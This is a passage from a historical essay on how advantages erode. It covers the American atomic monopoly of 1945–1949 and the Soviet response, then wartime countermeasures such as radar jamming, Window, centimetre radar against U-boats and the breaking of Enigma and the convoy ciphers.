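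The best-known public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

This timing makes sense if a leader attacks only when it expects its chances to get worse. While the monopoly lasted, American chances of a quick victory were improving because the stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949. The best moment to attack would have been just before the first Soviet test, but the president had no way of knowing when that would be. Holloway notes that the test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

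### What the monopoly bought

The United States did gain from the bomb. Bell argues that the bomb let the country make much larger commitments abroad while spending less on its armed forces, which shrank from over 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty with eleven other countries, although it had only two divisions in West Germany and no realistic plan to hold the continent. Bell thinks that without the bomb, the country would have had to keep a large army or give up these commitments.

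The savings helped pay for the Marshall Plan, which spent about $130 billion in 2016 dollars rebuilding Western Europe. Forrestal called this a "calculated risk". He wrote in 1947 that the years before any other power could attack America with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity".

Bell also thinks the bomb made American diplomacy bolder. The United States opposed Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey, supplied West Berlin by air during the blockade, and ran secret operations inside the Soviet bloc. In July 1948 it sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb.

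Bell acknowledges that the effect of the bomb is hard to separate from everything else that changed in 1945. The American economy was about three times the size of the Soviet one, and the U.S. military had begun planning its worldwide network of bases in 1943. His best evidence is that the United States later restrained some of its secret operations in Eastern Europe as Soviet nuclear forces grew, which suggests that its nuclear lead had made it more willing to run them.

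The historian Francis Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes a less favourable judgement by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, that atomic bombs have provided "precious little coercive leverage". This is compatible with most of Bell's account. The bomb made it safer for the United States to protect its friends and refuse Soviet demands, which is easier than forcing a rival to give something up. The main disputed case is Iran, where Truman later said that a nuclear threat had made Soviet troops leave in 1946. Holloway found that Truman made no explicit threats, which counts against this claim.

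### Whether the advantage was decisive

One can also argue that the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. The stockpile was small partly because American leaders let production slow after Japan surrendered. A government that wanted to dominate the world would have kept its factories, bombers and crews ready for war. It might not have needed to destroy the Soviet Union, since a few bombs on Moscow and the main arms factories might have made Stalin give in.

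Production could have been faster. By mid-August 1945 the United States had exploded three atomic devices in four weeks and was preparing another for use that month. If it had made three bombs a month from September, it would have reached the planners' minimum of 123 in January 1949, not much earlier than it actually did. At six a month it would have reached 123 in May 1947 and had 288 by the time of the Soviet test, more than Offtackle called for. Better designs would have helped too. Tests in the spring of 1948 showed how to make more bombs from the same amount of material, and by June 1950 the stockpile had risen to 292.

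The country would also have needed more crews and bases, and much better information. According to Battle, the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and its target folders were often out of date. It could have trained crews and lengthened runways in a year or two if it had stayed mobilised. But soldiers rioted in January 1946 because they wanted to go home sooner, and Secretary of State George Marshall said the country would not support a budget based on preparing for war. A president could have asked for such a budget anyway, but in 1945 he would have had to explain why the United States was arming against an ally.

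Japan's surrender is weak evidence that a few bombs would have been enough to coerce the Soviet Union. Japan surrendered after two, but it had already lost its navy, was under blockade, and had just been attacked by the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a victorious army in the middle of Europe and could have answered an atomic attack by occupying America's allies.

Even a Soviet surrender would not have given the United States lasting control. To stop the Soviet bomb project, the United States would have had to find the laboratories and plants, then occupy or inspect about a sixth of the world's land for as long as it wanted to remain the only nuclear power. It would also have had to stop Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952, and later France and China.

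American planners believed that the United States could win a long war against the Soviet Union in these years, and they were probably right. With full mobilisation it might have won faster, so in that sense it did decline to use an advantage. But that advantage fell far short of Bostrom's threshold of complete world domination, and the force it had in 1946 or 1947 could not have won quickly. The stockpile did not pass the planners' 1945 minimum until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

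## How the Soviet Union resisted without a bomb and then built one

In 1945 the Soviet Union could already check the United States by threatening Western Europe with its army. This threat could limit what the Americans did with their atomic lead but could not end it. The Soviet Union also started a crash programme to build its own atomic bomb, which would end the American monopoly but was of no use until it was finished.

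### An army close to Western Europe

American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions of several thousand soldiers each, and thought it could have 320 within thirty days of mobilising. About 30 to 35 of the 175 were in Eastern Europe. In March 1949 the British estimated that the West could muster only ten divisions and some smaller units against an attack. These figures, from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, help explain why American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months.

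The figure of 175 divisions made the army look larger than it was. Most divisions were short of soldiers in peacetime, although reservists could fill them quickly. In 1948 American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, and a mechanised division at two-thirds of an American armoured one. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, from about a decade later, lists about 100 combat-ready divisions at two-thirds strength and 70 more at one-third, which together had the manpower of only about 90 full divisions.

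Counts of the East European allies' divisions are even less certain. Avey credits the Soviet Union's allies with 90 to 100 less capable divisions. But NATO's secretary general, Ismay, wrote in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* that they had about 80 in 1954, almost double the 1947 total, which implies little more than 40 in 1947.

Some historians have argued that Western officials overestimated Soviet strength, whether deliberately or not. Avey replies that the error was too small to change the balance in Europe. A rough calculation supports him. Even if each Soviet division in Eastern Europe was worth only half an American one, together they equalled 15 to 17 American divisions, more than the West's ten. Another 135 to 140 Soviet divisions stood behind them. The Soviet Union cut its forces from about 11.3 million in 1945 to 2.8 million in 1948, according to the encyclopedia article *Soviet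 Army*, but it still had about twice as many soldiers as the United States.

The Soviet army could not reach America, because the Soviet Union had no long-range air force or ocean-going navy. It was a check on the United States only because American leaders cared about Western Europe, especially German industry, which could have made the Soviet Union much more dangerous if captured. It is hard to say how much this threat restrained Washington, since Truman had other reasons to reject preventive war.

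### Caution outside the Soviet sphere

Between 1945 and 1947, Stalin repeatedly sought gains outside the territory his troops held, but his army did not make him bold, and he backed down when he met resistance.

In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and Truman refused. On 27 August, three weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet military ordered its forces not to send any ships or planes towards Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands.

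Soviet troops also stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. Iran took the matter to the United Nations and sought American support, and the troops had left by May. Stalin did not send them back when Iran later broke an oil agreement.

The Soviet Union also pressed Turkey for control of the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. In August 1946 it sent a diplomatic note and moved modest forces into the region. Turkey refused with British and American backing, and Moscow dropped the demand.

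Stalin gave the Greek Communists little help. His government advised them against fighting the monarchy in 1945 and did not recognise the provisional government they set up in 1947.

Stalin may have had reasons for this caution other than the bomb. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, he accepted that the West had the leading role in Greece, and American troops were about to occupy Japan in large numbers. But there is good evidence that the bomb worried him. He said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "those with weak nerves", but privately he told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". The diplomat Andrei Gromyko later recalled that the General Staff feared the United States would use its first 10 to 15 bombs on Soviet cities. The United States had about that many by 1947.

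Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet side more flexible at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, deliberately took a hard line. The monopoly may therefore have made it harder for the United States to negotiate Soviet concessions.

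### The Berlin blockade

The most serious confrontation of the monopoly years was over Germany. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of the country and part of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948 the three Western powers agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. The Soviet Union stopped road traffic to the western half of Berlin on 19 June, and rail and river traffic five days later.

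Stalin could have waited for his own bomb before challenging the United States, but the West German state would probably have existed by then. Soviet leaders feared that it would join an alliance against them. They hoped the blockade of Berlin would force the Western powers either to reopen the whole German question or to leave the city. A worsening position can tempt a leading power into preventive war, but in this case it was the country without the bomb whose position was getting worse.

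The Soviet Union limited its blockade of Berlin. It began with minor harassment in the spring to see how the Americans would react. When the Americans and British started supplying the city by air, Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes and did not jam the radar. They also let trade continue between the western half of Berlin and the Soviet zone. In October 1948 American intelligence reported that this trade still met most of the western sectors' needs. The Soviet authorities had economic reasons to allow the trade and could not have stopped all of it, but the historian William Stivers concludes that the airlift would have failed if they had sealed off the city.

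Soviet forces in Germany did not prepare for a sudden attack. On 30 June the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft defences, mainly for Moscow. The American B-29 bombers that reached Britain in July did not visibly change Soviet behaviour. Avey suggests that Soviet leaders already expected a war to be nuclear, so they learned nothing new from the bombers.

Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers. At that meeting the Soviet Union committed to keeping the routes to Berlin open, and it failed to stop the new West German state. Its army around Berlin was by far the stronger, but that did not force the Americans to give way. Similarly, the Americans had been unable to make Stalin accept the Baruch Plan even though only they had atomic bombs.

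### Why states without nuclear weapons challenge those that have them

The Soviet Union was not the only country to take such a risk. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey cites a count of sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen in which neither side had the bomb. A nuclear monopoly therefore does not rule out war, though these totals don't show that nuclear weapons fail to deter, because several nuclear states are great powers that fight often.

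Avey argues that using nuclear weapons is risky even against an enemy that has none. A strike might destroy what the country is fighting for, harm its friends, bring new enemies into the war, or encourage other states to build bombs. The weaker side can try to increase these risks, for example by finding a powerful ally or stirring up world opinion. It can also reduce the benefits of a strike by fighting for limited aims that do not endanger the nuclear state's survival.

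This means that a non-nuclear state with a strong army has to be more careful than one with a weak army. A weak army poses little danger, so the nuclear state can deal with it without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could have driven the United States off the European continent, which would have given the Americans a strong reason to use the bomb. Avey therefore expects wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states mostly where the nuclear state also has much stronger conventional forces.

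Avey examines three other cases in detail. China fought American troops in Korea from 1950 but kept the fighting within the peninsula. Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the occupied Sinai in 1973 without planning to advance deep into it. President Anwar Sadat reportedly said later that he had held back because he knew "what Israel had", although Avey points out that Egypt's army was too weak to reconquer the Sinai anyway. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and refused to leave. Saddam Hussein knew the United States might use nuclear weapons, but he thought doing so would damage its reputation too much, and he had chemical weapons of his own.

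The Soviet case has the thinnest evidence. Avey acknowledges that few Soviet documents are available and that little direct evidence shows Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade. He relies instead on their general views of the bomb and on how well their behaviour fits his theory. It fits well, but a government that feared any long war with the United States, nuclear or not, might have behaved the same way.

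Mehta objects in *Book Review Roundtable* that the theory requires a challenger to know what its opponent would not tolerate, which may be impossible in a crisis. Ariel Petrovics, another contributor, notes that three of the four main cases involve the United States, which may be unusually restrained. Alexander Lanoszka argues that Avey has not ruled out a moral taboo as the reason nuclear states hold back, because the taboo had barely formed during most of his cases.

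Lanoszka also doubts that Israel understood in 1973 that Egypt's aims were limited. Its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly spoke of "the end of the third temple", meaning the possible collapse of the state. This is a serious problem for the theory because limited aims can protect an attacker only if the defender recognises them.

The challengers also had mixed results. In the same roundtable, Reid Pauly judges that China arguably gained the most. Egypt lost on the battlefield but recovered the Sinai through a US-mediated settlement. Iraq lost Kuwait and much of its army, and the Soviet Union got almost nothing from the blockade. Avey's theory explains how a follower can challenge a leader without provoking a nuclear attack, but it doesn't explain how the follower can win.

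### Building the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic project was small until 20 August 1945, when Stalin created a special committee to run it under Lavrentiy Beria, who had headed the secret police. In 1946 the government set a target date for the first test, but the test took place twenty months late.

Spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had already given the Soviet Union a great deal of information. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. The first Soviet bomb followed the design of the plutonium bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists also had the advantage of knowing, after Hiroshima, that an atomic bomb would work.

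According to Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first test might have come in 1950 or 1951. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than physicists, was responsible for the bomb. Yuli Khariton had led the design work, so he had an interest in defending the physicists. But a senior Russian intelligence official, whose agency might have wanted the credit, also said that the physicists had done most of the work. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* quotes him as saying that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it.

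The dates suggest that much work remained even with stolen designs. The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The first Soviet reactor, apparently based on an American one, started on 25 December 1946, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later. The Soviet Union probably would have taken longer without the designs, since it was poorer and recovering from a devastating war. But it still had to build larger reactors, make plutonium in them and extract it, which took about as long as it had taken the Americans.

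The Soviet Union's greatest shortage was of uranium. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The United States could get ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 per cent. It searched for deposits across Central Asia, mined uranium in the Urals, and took ore from Czechoslovakia and East Germany. At Elektrostal, near Moscow, a team of Germans under Nikolaus Riehl helped turn the ore into metal.

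The Soviet Union already had capable physicists before the war. Gordin argues that Stalin could speed up almost everything else by force. Stalin took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of his impoverished population. Spies could not have supplied the mines, factories or trained workers that the bomb required.

### Why most forecasts were too late

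Americans began predicting the first Soviet bomb as soon as the war ended, and almost all of them expected it later than it came.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952–55, with a normal peacetime effort |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
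| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

People with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Groves knew how much engineering the bomb required and how little uranium he had left for anyone else. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them, and most did not know about the uranium monopoly. Gordin thinks the physicists' forecasts were more accurate partly by luck, because the obstacles Groves had in mind did slow the Soviet project most. Neither group had allowed for how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome those obstacles.

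Many forecasters did not say whether they meant a first test, a working reactor or a usable stockpile. Some people who predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in five years were still giving the same five-year estimate long afterward.

The CIA had evidence that should have made it more cautious. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes reports from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany. By January 1947 the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a programme of that size.

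The CIA was also watching the wrong material, heavy water. A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either heavy water or pure graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the CIA knew the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, but did not know it had chosen graphite.

Steury also criticises the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, yet one of their calculations based on it was nearly right. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor and would take as long as the Americans had to get from there to a bomb. That gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date, four months after the actual test. If they had known that the reactor had started in December 1946, the same method would have given early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. But they treated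 this date as the worst case and thought 1953 much more likely.

### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and kept the test secret. The United States had started building a system in 1947 to detect foreign tests, and by the spring of 1949 it was routinely collecting air samples. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

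More flights, British air samples and rainwater from Alaska and Washington confirmed a nuclear explosion. Scientists also worked out that the bomb had used plutonium. Three days before Truman announced the test on 23 September, CIA analysts again named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons programme. Gordin writes that they also feared an attack before they had built up a stockpile. According to Holloway, they did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December. American forecasts had predicted a later date for the first Soviet bomb, which probably helped to protect the Soviet Union by making an attack seem less urgent.

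For at least the first months after the test, the Soviet army remained a more useful check than the bomb. It had been available throughout the American monopoly and did not depend on catching up with American technology. But it worked only because the Soviet Union was close to something the Americans valued, and it could not protect Soviet cities from atomic bombs. The bomb project could not protect them either until it succeeded, and in the meantime it gave the Americans a possible reason to attack. After it succeeded, the Soviet Union could begin building a force that threatened the United States itself.

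Historians disagree about how quickly the bomb changed Soviet policy. Burr thinks it emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the Communist victory in China, because the Soviet Union still had so few bombs.

The United States responded to the Soviet test by trying to open a new lead. In January 1950 Truman announced that it would develop the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. In November 1952 the Americans tested a device that proved the basic design. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and an equivalent of the American design in November 1955, three years after the American test.

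## Radar, codebreaking and wartime countermeasures

The Soviet Union took four years to end the American atomic monopoly because it had to build the same weapon. A countermeasure can cancel an advantage sooner and more cheaply, as cloth masks did after the first gas attack at Ypres. Britain and Germany repeatedly countered each other's technology in this way during the Second World War. Both used radio waves to find their targets, and anyone within range of a radio signal can listen to it, jam it or imitate it.

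### British radar in 1940

A radar set sends out radio pulses and times their echoes to measure an object's distance. In the summer of 1940, British coastal stations could detect aircraft up to a hundred miles out to sea, according to *The Blitz*, part of an officially commissioned history of the Royal Air Force (RAF). This meant controllers could keep their fighters on the ground until a raid was coming and then send them straight to it.

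Germany also had good radar. Britain's lead was mainly in the telephone lines and control rooms that turned radar reports into orders within minutes. On 12 August 1940 German aircraft bombed several British radar stations, but crews soon had most of them working again, and within days Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, doubted that such attacks were worth continuing. Germany had a more effective countermeasure by 12 February 1942, when it jammed the coastal radar while three of its large warships sailed through the English Channel. By then, nineteen months had passed since the air battle over southern England began, and more than a year since Germany gave up its daylight offensive.

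In 1940 Germany had more success attacking at night than by day. British coastal radar faced the sea, so once raiders crossed the coast, observers on the ground had to follow them by eye in daylight and by ear in the dark. A bomber flying at 20,000 feet and 300 miles an hour would travel a mile and a half before its sound reached the ground, and five or six miles before a shell could burst. A few British fighters carried small radar sets, but even the best had a range of under four miles. When the main night offensive opened on 7 September, the fighters rarely found any bombers. Darkness also made it hard for the German crews to find their targets, but they had a secret device to help them.

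### The German bombing beams

The device was called Knickebein ("crooked leg") and used two radio beams. A pilot flying along the first beam heard a continuous note, which broke up into dots or dashes if he strayed to one side. He dropped his bombs where the second beam crossed the first. The system was accurate to about a square mile, and every German bomber could use it because it used the standard receiver for landing in bad weather.

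R. V. Jones, a young physicist in British air intelligence, worked out from captured airmen and other sources that the beams existed. An expert on radio waves objected that a short-wave beam from Germany would not bend far enough around the earth to reach a bomber over England. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, when Jones explained the idea to Prime Minister Winston Churchill, someone else at the meeting asked why German pilots would need a beam when British pilots managed without one. Churchill ordered a search anyway. On the night of 21 June 1940, an RAF aircraft found a beam less than half a mile wide that passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines.

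Britain's countermeasures against Knickebein cost very little. Engineers built crude jammers out of hospital machines that heated patients' tissue with radio waves, and installed others in police stations. They also adapted British beacons to retransmit the German signals, which blurred the beam or created a false crossing point short of the target. These measures were ready by the time the main night offensive began, eleven weeks after the discovery. By November the German air force preferred moonlight for its biggest raids because it knew the British could interfere with Knickebein, according to *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of the British official history.

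Germany also had two systems more precise than Knickebein. X-Gerät used extra cross-beams to measure a bomber's speed over the ground and calculate when to release the bombs. Some German bombers already carried it when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, according to HistoryNet. With Y-Gerät, equipment on the bomber sent a ground station's signal straight back, and a controller worked out the distance from the delay. Both systems needed special equipment, so only selected units used them, often to mark a target with fire bombs for the other crews. *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists the wartime code names of the RAF's jammers: Aspirin for Knickebein, Bromide for X-Gerät and Benjamin for Y-Gerät. The Germans tended to set up their X-Gerät beams some hours before a raid, so the British could often predict the target.

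Jamming did not stop the bombing, which killed more than 13,000 civilians in September and October 1940. London was so large that bombers could hit it without precise navigation. On the night of 14 November, 449 bombers attacked Coventry and killed about 554 people. The moon was so bright that the crews hardly needed their navigation beams. British fighters flew 125 sorties that night and shot down no bombers. The countermeasures made German bombing less accurate, especially on dark nights, but to shoot the bombers down Britain still needed better night fighters and radar that worked over land.

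### Strips of foil over Hamburg

The British devised a radar countermeasure code-named Window in late 1941 but did not use it until July 1943. It was a bundle of metal foil strips that, when thrown from an aircraft, made an echo like that of another aircraft. A strip reflects radar strongly if it is half as long as the radar's wavelength. The Würzburg, a German radar that guided guns and fighters, had a wavelength of about 50 centimetres, and Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* reports that strips ten inches (about 25 centimetres) long worked best against it.

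The British waited to use metal strips against German radar because the strips would work just as well against their own. The government's leading scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, warned that Germany would copy the idea and could then launch a new Blitz, according to *Chaff (countermeasure)*. The Germans had already been testing metal strips in strict secrecy since 1941, according to *Düppel considerations*. They also held back for fear of giving the idea to the RAF, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, though the RAF already had it.

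Using Window even once would reveal how it worked, so the British had to decide when it would hurt Germany more than a German copy would hurt them. By the summer of 1943 the RAF was sending far more bombers over Germany than Germany could send against Britain. British fighters were also getting radars with much shorter wavelengths, which the British expected to work despite German copies of Window.

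On the night of 24 July 1943, nearly 800 bombers attacked Hamburg and dropped Window on the way. German ground controllers could no longer pick out individual bombers for their fighters, and the RAF lost only 12 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* points out that the RAF had held Window back for more than a year. Over the next ten days British and American bombing killed between 34,000 and 40,000 people in the city, most of them in a firestorm on the night of 27 July.

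The German defences recovered quickly. Single-engined fighters nicknamed "Wild Boar" hunted by sight above the burning cities instead of waiting for instructions from radar controllers. Weapons and Warfare calls the tactic a last resort but a very successful one. On the night of 23 August, a month after the first use of Window, the RAF lost 56 of 727 bombers on a raid against Berlin. Berlin was much farther away than Hamburg, so comparing the two raids exaggerates the recovery. But from the autumn, night fighters also received a longer-wavelength radar, and the existing strips had little effect on it.

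Window made the attack on Hamburg far more destructive but did not decide the bombing campaign. According to a Canadian official history, most workers who had fled the city came back and resumed work, and German morale did not collapse until 1945. Lindemann's fear also came true in a small way in early 1944, when German bombers dropped strips over London and confused some of the defences, but there were too few bombers to repeat the Blitz.

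### Centimetre radar and the U-boats

German submarines, or U-boats, spent most of their time on the surface, where they were faster and could recharge their batteries. From early 1941 Allied aircraft carried radar with a wavelength of about one and a half metres that could find them there. The Germans captured a set in the spring of 1942 and by that summer were testing a receiver called Metox, which warned a crew when radar was sweeping over their boat. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G, describes Metox as a hurried and fragile device with a range of about six miles. It still worked well. A warning receiver has an advantage in range because the radar pulse only has to reach it, while the radar needs the pulse to reach the target and return.

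In February and March 1943 Allied aircraft introduced radar with a wavelength of ten centimetres. Metox, the U-boats' radar warning receiver, could not detect wavelengths below sixty centimetres, so aircraft began to appear over U-boats without warning, sometimes in complete darkness.

On 3 February 1943 a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam carrying a nine-centimetre radar for mapping the ground. Germany had closed its own laboratories for such short wavelengths two months earlier, and in January the air ministry had called the decision irrevocable. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, writes that within two weeks of finding the set the Germans created a committee with far-reaching powers to study it. It first met on 22 February. On 7 March a U-boat captain, Hartenstein, reported by radio that the Allies had "a new kind of radar"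 and that Metox was useless against it.

Hartenstein was right, but U-boat headquarters took about six more months to reach the same conclusion. First its experts guessed that the radar pulses had become inaudible in headphones, and added a visual indicator to Metox. By chance, Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean were using inaudible signals at the time, so the indicator seemed to work. Then the experts suspected infra-red detectors and covered U-boats in special paint. In August they decided aircraft were homing on radiation from Metox itself, and ordered captains to lock part of the set away. The Allies had considered homing on these emissions but dropped the idea as impractical.

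The Germans had identified the ten-centimetre radar by September 1943. Their first receiver for it, Naxos, broke easily and gave very little warning. A U-boat's crew had to attach the aerial every time the boat surfaced and take it off before diving, and one captain was lost at sea while removing it. A better aerial made Naxos effective in February 1944, about a year after the radar arrived.

By then the Allies had won the campaign in the North Atlantic. Behrens's *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (1954) gives the losses there.

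| Month in 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 |
| March | 48 | 6 |
| April | 20 | 10 |
| May | 19 | 34 |

The German commander, Karl Dönitz, withdrew his boats from the convoy routes in May. They returned in September with new torpedoes, guns and receivers, but in October the Germans lost seven boats for every ship they sank.

Ten-centimetre radar was only one cause of this defeat. Of the 60 U-boats lost from February to May, land-based aircraft sank 30, surface ships 27 and carrier aircraft three. The Allies had also added escorts and air patrols that spring. Some of the escorts also had ten-centimetre radar, which the Royal Navy had been fitting to ships since 1941, so nobody can neatly separate the radar's effect from that of the ships and aircraft that carried it.

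### Which answers came too late

| Advantage | In use from | Effective answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| British coastal radar | July 1940, when the battle began | Jamming, February 1942 | 19 months |
| Knickebein beams | September 1940, on a large scale | Jammers, summer 1940 | None |
| Metre-wave radar in aircraft | Early 1941 | Metox, summer 1942 | About 18 months |
| Ten-centimetre radar in aircraft | February 1943 | Improved Naxos, February 1944 | About 12 months |
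| Window | July 1943 | "Wild Boar" fighters, August 1943 | About 1 month |

British coastal radar and ten-centimetre radar both helped decide a campaign before Germany had an effective countermeasure. In both cases the defenders needed to hold out for only a few months, so a countermeasure that arrived a year later could not undo the result. Germany had to win air superiority before the autumn weather of 1940 made an invasion impossible, and in 1943 it could not keep losing more than thirty U-boats a month.

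The length of these intervals had little to do with the cost of the device. A warning receiver was much simpler than the radar it detected, and German industry could have built one for ten-centimetre waves earlier if the navy had asked for it. The year's delay arose mostly because the Germans were looking for the wrong thing. Knickebein failed quickly because Jones identified it before they depended on it.

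### Enigma

The U-boat crews at least knew that something was finding them, but a leader that reads its rival's messages can often hide that it has any advantage at all, because the rival will blame its losses on spies, patrols or bad luck.

The German armed forces enciphered most of their important radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Each time the operator pressed a key, the machine's rotors turned and changed how it substituted letters. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings and starting position. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, machines called bombes tested possible settings against a crib, a guess at the wording of part of a message. Good cribs came from notices about mines, which the German navy often sent both in Enigma and in a simpler dockyard cipher that Bletchley had already broken.

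The British gave decrypted messages to a small number of commanders, under rules designed to keep the Germans from suspecting the source. A commander was not supposed to act on a message unless the Germans could explain the action in some other way. Before attacking a supply ship, for example, the British might send an aircraft to fly over it so that the crew would report being spotted.

Bletchley's information was most useful to convoys when it let them steer around U-boats, but these diversions were harder to disguise. As sinkings fell in 1941, Dönitz began to suspect that the British were reading his messages. German intelligence assured him that nobody could break Enigma, but he insisted on better security, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology. On 1 February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats started using an Enigma with a fourth rotor.

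Bletchley had already worked out the wiring of the new rotor but could no longer read the messages. Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that Bletchley had no four-rotor bombes, and that the fourth rotor and the part next to it multiplied the number of settings to test by 104. A job that had taken one bombe an hour would now have taken more than four days. The German navy had also replaced the code book for its weather reports, which had supplied cribs.

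On 30 October 1942 the British destroyer *Petard* forced a U-boat, U-559, to the surface in the Mediterranean. Three sailors boarded it and recovered code books, including the new one for weather reports. Two of them drowned when they went back for the Enigma machine. Weather stations on shore had only three-rotor machines, so U-boats had to set their fourth rotor to a neutral position when sending weather reports. Bletchley could break these reports with its existing bombes and then try just 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read the day's other messages. On 13 December it was again able to tell the navy where the U-boats were, according to *Triton Strikes Back*. The navy had gone without this information for more than ten months, though Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4* gives the gap as nine because it counts only to the capture of the documents.

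U-boats sank 129 ships in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August, according to the Naval Historical Review. The loss of Enigma was only part of the cause. After the United States entered the war, Dönitz had sent U-boats to attack ships sailing alone off the American coast, where Bletchley would have had no convoys to steer away from them even if it could read Enigma. The loss probably mattered more from the summer onward, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in growing numbers.

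### German reading of the convoy ciphers

German naval codebreakers were also reading Allied messages. Britain, the United States and Canada arranged their convoys in Naval Cipher No. 3, which worked in two steps. A clerk looked up each word in a code book to get a number, then added another number from a secret table. If two clerks happened to use the same part of the table, an enemy could subtract one message from the other. With *a* and *b* as the code numbers and *k* as the number from the table,

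(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*.

The secret number disappears, and what is left depends only on the code book. The Germans had recovered the book and could usually read part of a message with three messages that overlapped in this way, and sometimes with only two. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another American naval history, adds that the Allies sent far too many messages in this cipher, and that many followed a standard pattern.

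Behrens used Dönitz's captured war diary to study how much reading Allied convoy messages helped the Germans. The diary mentions useful decrypts for only 3 of 100 North Atlantic convoys from July to December 1942, but for 21 of 79 from January to May 1943. Reading specific convoy messages therefore seems to have helped most after Bletchley had got back into the U-boat cipher, when each side was reading the other's messages. These counts are minimums, since earlier decrypts had also taught Dönitz the convoys' usual routes and timetables.

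To measure the effect, Behrens calculated the area that a U-boat effectively searched in a day. The number of convoys the U-boats should find is

*C* = *QTH*/*A*,

where *Q* is that area, *T* is the number of days U-boats spent on patrol, *H* is the average number of convoys at sea, and *A* is the size of the ocean region. Against convoys that the diary does not link to decrypts, *Q* was about 1,900 square miles. Against the others it was 3,950. With *T* = 18,666, *H* = 6.6 and *A* = 3 million square miles, U-boats without decrypts should have found 78 convoys instead of the 91 they did find. At the average of 2.56 sinkings per convoy found without decrypts, they would have sunk about 199 ships instead of 263.

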